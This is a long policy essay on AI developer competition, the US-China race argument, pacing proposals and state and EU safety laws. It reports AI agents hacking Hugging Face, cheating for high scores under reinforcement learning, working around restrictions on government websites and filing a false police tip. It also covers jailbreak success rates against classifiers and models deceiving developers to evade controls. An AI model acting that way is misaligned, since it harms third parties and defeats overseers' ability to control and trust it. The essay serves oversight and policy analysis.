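According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and can teach it to cheat. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were seeking a high score and had no long-term scheme. Anthropic found that its model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

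Competition is a more plausible explanation for the weak containment than for the models' flaws, which a company with no competitors could also have trained into them. Commercial haste also doesn't explain why a test by a government institute, which has no product to sell, went wrong. To improve containment after the incidents, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and pauses the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Neither measure seems to have required a scientific breakthrough, so both companies could probably have acted earlier. They may have been in too much of a hurry, or they may not have foreseen the problem. Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, so it evidently knew that its security was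 behind.

More cases came to light on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

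OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an incident. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another swarm of the company's agents took over a German wiki page and that OpenAI did not make this public. Such delays would undermine the quick detection that pacing requires, since a company that takes two months to notice what its model did can't tell others before then.

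Two employees left AI companies in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, took the extinction warning seriously but judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

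Coxon and Robinson had seen their companies from the inside and gave up desirable jobs, but they complained about irresponsibility and culture, which can be problems even at a company with no rivals. The employees' July letter is better evidence about the cause because it directly blamed competitive pressure, and signatories such as Amodei had no wish to embarrass their own companies.

### Anthropic's race to the top

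Competition can also raise standards, through a race to the top in which a company gains by being more careful than its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may have to copy its practices to attract the same staff. When a recruit tells Amodei that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He reports a similar effect from customers and the media.

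Safety frameworks are the best example. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. Governments were also asking for such policies, including at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so recruitment and reputation may not fully explain their spread. Companies can also copy one another in weakening their policies, which is why Williams and Freund fear the effect of Anthropic's retreat.

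Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front has more influence over the others but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the best practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, the gains in safety don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can still improve its rivals' practices from behind, only less strongly. If so, the race to the top gives Anthropic less reason to keep building the most powerful models.

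The recruiting story also has a weakness, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not the practices influenced them. Mowshowitz still thinks the effect on other companies is usually good.

### From rejecting a pause to asking for a slower pace

In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause because he thought the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By September 2026, he thought that had changed completely. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

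Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a misaligned swarm could do. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

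Amodei abandoned the view that a company could deal with the risks of AI by investing heavily in safety while developing its models as fast as it could. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay "a real reversal", but that is half right, because Amodei never conceded that the 2023 letter had been correct. In November 2026 he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

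Amodei's new position also fits the policy Anthropic had adopted in February. He asked for limits that would bind the whole industry, and offered to act alone only on smaller steps, such as admitting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's position in the race had improved a good deal since 2023, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader has reason to favour a pause before its rivals do. Amodei's argument therefore now matches his company's interest, though this doesn't show that he is insincere.

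Musk and Altman both responded warmly, but such agreement is easy to give. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, and he announced xAI less than four months later. OpenAI has better evidence to offer, because it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and reported another pause in September.

### What restraint has cost

Anthropic cites several sacrifices as proof that it can resist competitive pressure. In spring 2026, for example, it withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic lost sales but gave up much less of its technical lead, because a company can keep using a model in its own research without selling it.

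After the incidents in July, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that safety required "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Both companies paused only after something had gone wrong.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls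 for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is experimental. Researchers can still use the previous model during it, so Anthropic loses only the new model's improvement over that one.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the delay is short given how fast models are improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

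Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if given enough access.

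Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though the rise may have had other causes and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. If caution pleases investors, that is good for the race to the top, but it also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic would be cautious when caution costs it money.

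### The same company without rivals

The closest we can get to observing OpenAI or Anthropic without competitors is to compare each company with its own past. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it might have appeared before ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Claude, after six months of testing that also began before ChatGPT set off the commercial race. By 2025, when OpenAI had several strong competitors, it was reportedly testing a new model in days.

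This is what we would expect if competition makes companies less careful. But the companies also automated their tests and gained experience between 2022 and 2025, and a comparison over time can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of competition. The evidence is also selective in both directions, because companies publicize their delays and keep quiet about shortcuts, while the employees who talk to reporters are mostly the unhappy ones.

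Anthropic's policy change is the strongest evidence for the claim that competition makes developers less careful, because the company gave competition as its reason. This one case shows that rivalry can make even a developer that advertises its caution give up a written promise. It can't show how much more dangerous the resulting models are, particularly as Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The six-week delay may be more informative once it ends. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not made enough progress by January, and by then a rival may have a stronger model on sale.

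## What the United States and China are doing, and the objection that rivals will not stop

China is the rival that worries American officials most, and American law cannot bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Opponents of restraint conclude that if America slows down alone, an authoritarian state will take the lead. Some would add that this would make nobody safer, because China would build the same dangerous systems a few months later.

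### Two fears about losing

Marc Andreessen said the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance" and the West does not. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both men.

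Politicians took up the argument. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, announced a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose an arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opens with the words "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

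In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need to keep up. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He now combines export controls with pacing AI development. If the controls lengthen the American lead, American developers can slow down for a while without falling behind.

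These people fear different things. Amodei thinks the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could gain a decisive advantage. So does Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Several of Trump's advisers are thinking of a contest for market share. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction", and for David Sacks winning means that the world runs on American technology. A few weeks of safety testing could hardly decide a contest for market share. The delay might decide the contest Amodei fears, but the winner would also have the system that people are most likely to lose control of.

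In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten from the time of GPT-4, Scott Alexander argued that most technologies do not give the country that first develops them a decisive advantage. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but his country did not come to rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. When America invented the stealth bomber, its enemies had slightly worse planes. Alexander expected AI to be similar unless it could improve itself so suddenly that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. In that case, he argued, nobody would have time to correct the system between versions, so alignment would matter more than who came first.

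This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses alignment and also insists on winning. But the length of a lead still matters, because there are many possibilities between electricity and starships. A country whose models were six months ahead at finding software flaws could break into a rival's power grid without any sudden leap in intelligence. Alexander conceded that a lead might tip "the balance of a badly timed war". He also doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself, because computing power was often the limit, but a sudden leap looks less remote now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

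### How far ahead America is

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander later divided the race into computing power, models and applications. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He also cited the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projected that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. The ratio would fall to about two if Washington approved the chip sales it was then considering.

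The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

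Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but the missing orders are relevant to an old dispute over chip sales. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Alexander answered that China would take the American chips and develop its own anyway. If China is passing up chips it could buy, then offering to sell them does little to keep it dependent. But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators predict tighter American controls will only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

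The lead in models is much shorter. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

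Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They measure the national gap only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead is probably longer than estimated. Developers can also train models to do well on the usual benchmarks, which may partly explain why the general gap looks smaller than the one in cybersecurity.

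Even so, three months is much less than the one to two years that a tenfold advantage in computing power was supposed to provide. Alexander himself suggests a likely reason, that each country quickly copies or steals most of the other's advances. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, cites an earlier measurement in which the performance gap shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that will be gone within months. His argument is convincing if the countries are competing for commercial gain, but it won't persuade someone who expects a lead of a few months to be decisive.

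Alexander expected China to do best in applications. It was already ahead in most kinds of advanced manufacturing, and its government could push AI into factories, drones and robots despite objections about jobs or copyright. I know of no figure for this lead as simple as the ones for chips and models, and the available signs are indirect.

### What safety rules would cost

Alexander also estimated how much safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would reduce the American lead. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion,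 so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure about tenfold, to 1%. He added another 1% for the next demands he expected, which were outside audits and chips whose location governments can check. If America could train a model ten times bigger than China's best before the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times bigger afterwards (10/1.02).

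Alexander considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. The table covers those cases, along with one in which America starts with only twice China's computing power. The last column uses his figure of one to two years for a tenfold lead and assumes that each further tenfold increase adds another one to two years.

| Added to training costs | Lead left, starting from 10 to 1 | Lead left, starting from 2 to 1 | Time lost |
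|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 1.96 | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 1.8 | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% (ten rules at 10% each) | 5 | 1 (no lead) | 4–7 months |

Losing a few days matters little, even with a three-month lead, but ten heavy rules together would erase that lead. Chip sales that cut the ratio from ten to two would do as much damage as rules that added 400% to the cost of training. Some people who oppose safety rules because of China have favoured such sales.

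This estimate is weakest where it treats delay as just another expense. A law that made developers hold every finished model for 30 days would use up a third of a three-month lead in public products, however cheap the tests were. The developer would lose less of its lead in research, since it could use the model internally and start work on the next one.

Some rules could also protect the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they guard unreleased models against theft. If a theft would erase America's entire three-month lead, rules that delay American developers by three to six days would make up for the delay by lowering the chance of such a theft by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Nobody knows whether SB 53 lowers it that much, but the reduction needed is modest, and Alexander is right that even the direction of the effect on the lead is uncertain. The China objection is weak against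 testing, reporting and security rules.

### What a slower pace would cost

Pacing is different because it uses up more of the lead each month. The next table shows how long an American lead would last if American developers slowed down by a given share while China continued at full speed.

| American lead | 2% slower | 10% slower | 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, models in general) | 12.5 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
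| 6 months (Epoch AI's lower figure, cybersecurity) | 25 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 18 months (the middle of Alexander's range) | 75 years | 15 years | 3 years |

In each case the total delay by the time China draws level equals the original lead. Working at half speed for six months, for instance, delays progress by three months. So a country with a three-month lead can gain at most three months of extra safety work before its rival catches up, but Amodei wanted an extra year or two. The objection is correct on this point, because an American slowdown on the scale Amodei has in mind needs a much longer lead or China's participation.

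The arithmetic slightly understates the benefit of restraint, though, because a follower that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. If half of China's progress came from American advances, cutting American progress by half would cut Chinese progress by a quarter. A three-month American lead would then last a year and allow six months of delay. No one has measured China's dependence on American advances well enough to plan around it.

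Better export controls could help too, which is why Amodei's combination is attractive. If America's lead doubled, it could delay for twice as long without falling behind. But the same controls make an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to trust a country that is openly trying to hold it back. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected it to tighten the controls further anyway, which it did in November.

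### What China is aiming for

China's State Council set out a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans have cited it ever since as proof of a race. More recent documents are mainly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). It aims to spread AI applications through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

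The Chinese government's actions fit these documents. The government hasn't gathered the country's chips into one national project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines instead.

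China specialists explain this in different ways. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford points to culture, because Chinese discussions of AGI mostly lack the American story of one heroic laboratory crossing a frontier. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them. If Ng is right, China could change course once it has enough chips, whereas Sheehan's and Webster's accounts suggest that more chips alone would change less.

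But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it, but he is pursuing it through machines that act in the physical world. Aschenbrenner, who is not a China specialist, predicted that the Party would eventually "wake up to AGI", and an absence of plans in March 2026 does not rule that out.

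The government's intentions also don't settle how dangerous Chinese AI is. Whatever the government plans, a company three months behind the frontier can build a system that escapes its control. Intentions matter more for diplomacy, because a government that values AI mainly for its factories and hospitals would give up less by agreeing to limit superintelligence than one that saw superintelligence as the key to world power. *Racing* may also be the wrong word for a country that has chosen to follow closely and focus on applications, though the leading country still has to decide how small a lead it will accept.

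### Who gains from talk of a race

American companies have cited China to oppose regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen's venture capital firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules for training data.

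In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer, which collected these cases, quoted Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

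Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He says it assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. The measurements above are evidence against the first assumption and, for the rules Alexander studied, also make the second doubtful.

None of this shows that the objection is false, since a company that wants looser copyright rules may also be right about Chinese AI. It is fairer to ask whether those who cite China act as though they believe the objection. Nvidia has lobbied to sell China advanced chips, and David Sacks opposed both safety rules and many of the limits on chip exports. His two positions are consistent if, as he argues, chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but the evidence for that theory has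 weakened.

People who wanted more regulation have also used the talk of a race. Researchers worried about catastrophic AI helped to shape the export controls of 2022 by arguing that whoever reached AGI first might dominate permanently. The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the institutions that spread these ideas. In 2025 Greg Brockman helped to launch a political fund that opposes policies which "enable China to gain global AI superiority", but in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

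The story may be partly self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. One remark is slight evidence, but it is what we would expect to hear from the other side of a security dilemma.

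### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments still agreed, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

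Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they did not agree on any limits to what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

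An incident channel is useful mostly after something has gone wrong, as Abiri points out in an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The channel also depends on governments knowing what happens inside their own companies. Washington could not have warned Beijing promptly about the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

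A Chinese state-media account had more detailed plans for the next session. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wanted the two sides to define which risks count as major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also wanted deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. If American and Chinese testers could agree on which capabilities are dangerous, they would remove one of the main obstacles to restraint. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated only when they knew where the danger line was.

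It is unclear whether that session has taken place. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said it would be "in November 2026". On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He did not commit to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Five days later Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

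In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. If Beijing confirms his account, this is the closest thing to a limit that the two have accepted. But it only covers the use of AI in war and would not slow AI development.

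At least in public, the American president has been more hostile to international limits than the Chinese one. That doesn't make Xi a reliable partner. He gives up nothing by calling for human control, and the country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country behind also has more reason to keep racing during a pause. But the claim that China would never stop is still a prediction. Trump has not offered to slow American development if China does the same, and Xi has not proposed a limit that would bind his own companies. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

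## Guardrails on developers and how well they have worked

Whatever Trump and Xi agree on, each government will still have to get its own companies to comply. As of early December 2026, American developers worked under their own safeguards, a few state laws and some voluntary promises. The strictest limits were still proposals. The table lists the guardrails in order, starting with those on the model itself and moving outwards.

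| Guardrail | Who checks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training and misuse filters | The developer | In use |
| Tests tied to capability thresholds | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | In use |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | State officials, the European Commission | In force in California and the EU, from January 2027 in New York |
| Annual audits | Independent auditors | Law in Illinois, first due in 2028 |
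| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors | Just begun at Anthropic |
| Approval before release | A federal regulator | Proposed |
| Liability for harm | Courts | Older laws in use, stricter ones proposed |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | A regulator | Proposed, with a short voluntary trial |
| Shared capability limits | Nobody named | Proposed |

### Filters around the model

A developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and usually adds classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. For example, a classifier blocks an exchange that looks like help with a biological weapon. The developer decides what to block and checks how well the classifiers work, and it faces no penalty for weak classifiers unless a law or a court imposes one.

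Filters do well against casual misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Claude against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. With classifiers, the model's refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running it took about 24% more computing power.

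An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, sixteen attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. The true odds are lower because real attempts resemble one another and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But filters were getting better. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Filters also depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

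The incidents of 2026 exposed a different gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI protects the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains and experiments. Developers have a good reason to do this, because testers can't measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. But it leaves the testing environment as the main barrier between the model and everyone else. Developers also monitor what their models do, but *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own research found this gets harder as models become more capable.

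### Tests with consequences

Developers test new models for the dangerous capabilities named in their safety frameworks, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

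Such results are often hard to interpret. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the model seems to make success two and a half times as likely. But a gap at least this large would turn up about four times in ten even if the model made no difference. A developer can respond by recruiting hundreds of novices, which takes time, or by assuming the model does help and adding the safeguards anyway, but competition makes both options less attractive.

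The tests influence decisions, but not predictably. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "critical" cybersecurity rating. The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides how to respond to the result. It can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Tests can detect only dangers that someone has thought of, and Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know which capabilities the next models will bring and that "we may not be testing for them today".

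### Frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary promises into legal requirements. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

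Under SB 53, a developer may not break its own framework, but it may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not forbid the change. It therefore does more to make developers keep their stated commitments than to stop them from weakening those commitments under competitive pressure.

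New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's law. It has the same revenue threshold but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach and much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses a systemic risk. A company that offers such a model in Europe has to notify the European Commission, test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

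The EU has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge its rules. The rules may also miss part of the problem, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. It is unclear how far the Act would apply to experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face. California's requirement to report on internal use is better suited to the danger from such models, although its fines are smaller.

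### One incident under two state laws

Not every mishap has to be reported. California's law counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
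- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a developer with revenue just over $500 million discovers an incident of the fourth kind at nine in the morning on Monday 1 March 2027. New York gives the developer 72 hours, until nine on Thursday morning, to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would require the developer to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

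If the developer keeps quiet and the states find out, each can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of its annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours' worth. A repeat violation in New York could cost $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is about ten minutes' worth. The EU's maximum fine would be about eleven days' revenue for the larger company and slightly more for the smaller one, because €15 million is more than 3% of the smaller company's turnover. The American fines are so small that they can hardly deter a frontier developer, so the state laws have to work mainly through the publicity and lawsuits that follow when a concealed incident comes out.

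Two features weaken the deadlines further. First, they start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never miss one. California says in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Second, the developer makes the first judgement on whether an incident qualifies. Since that attack injured nobody, it would probably count only if OpenAI accepted that its agents had deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater.

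Competing developers don't learn much from these reports either, because California keeps them confidential and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Officials get an early warning, but developers don't get the timely information about one another that would help them pace themselves.

### Audits

Independent audits address the objection that developers assess their own safety. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence should produce results sooner. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and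 hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is a voluntary promise to the president, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

Audits of this kind are too new to have shown whether they work. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. At about half of them, auditors were chosen at random, were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

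Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is under control, but the lesson about incentives still applies. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient, especially when there are only six customers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would be cheap to add.

### Evaluators who stay

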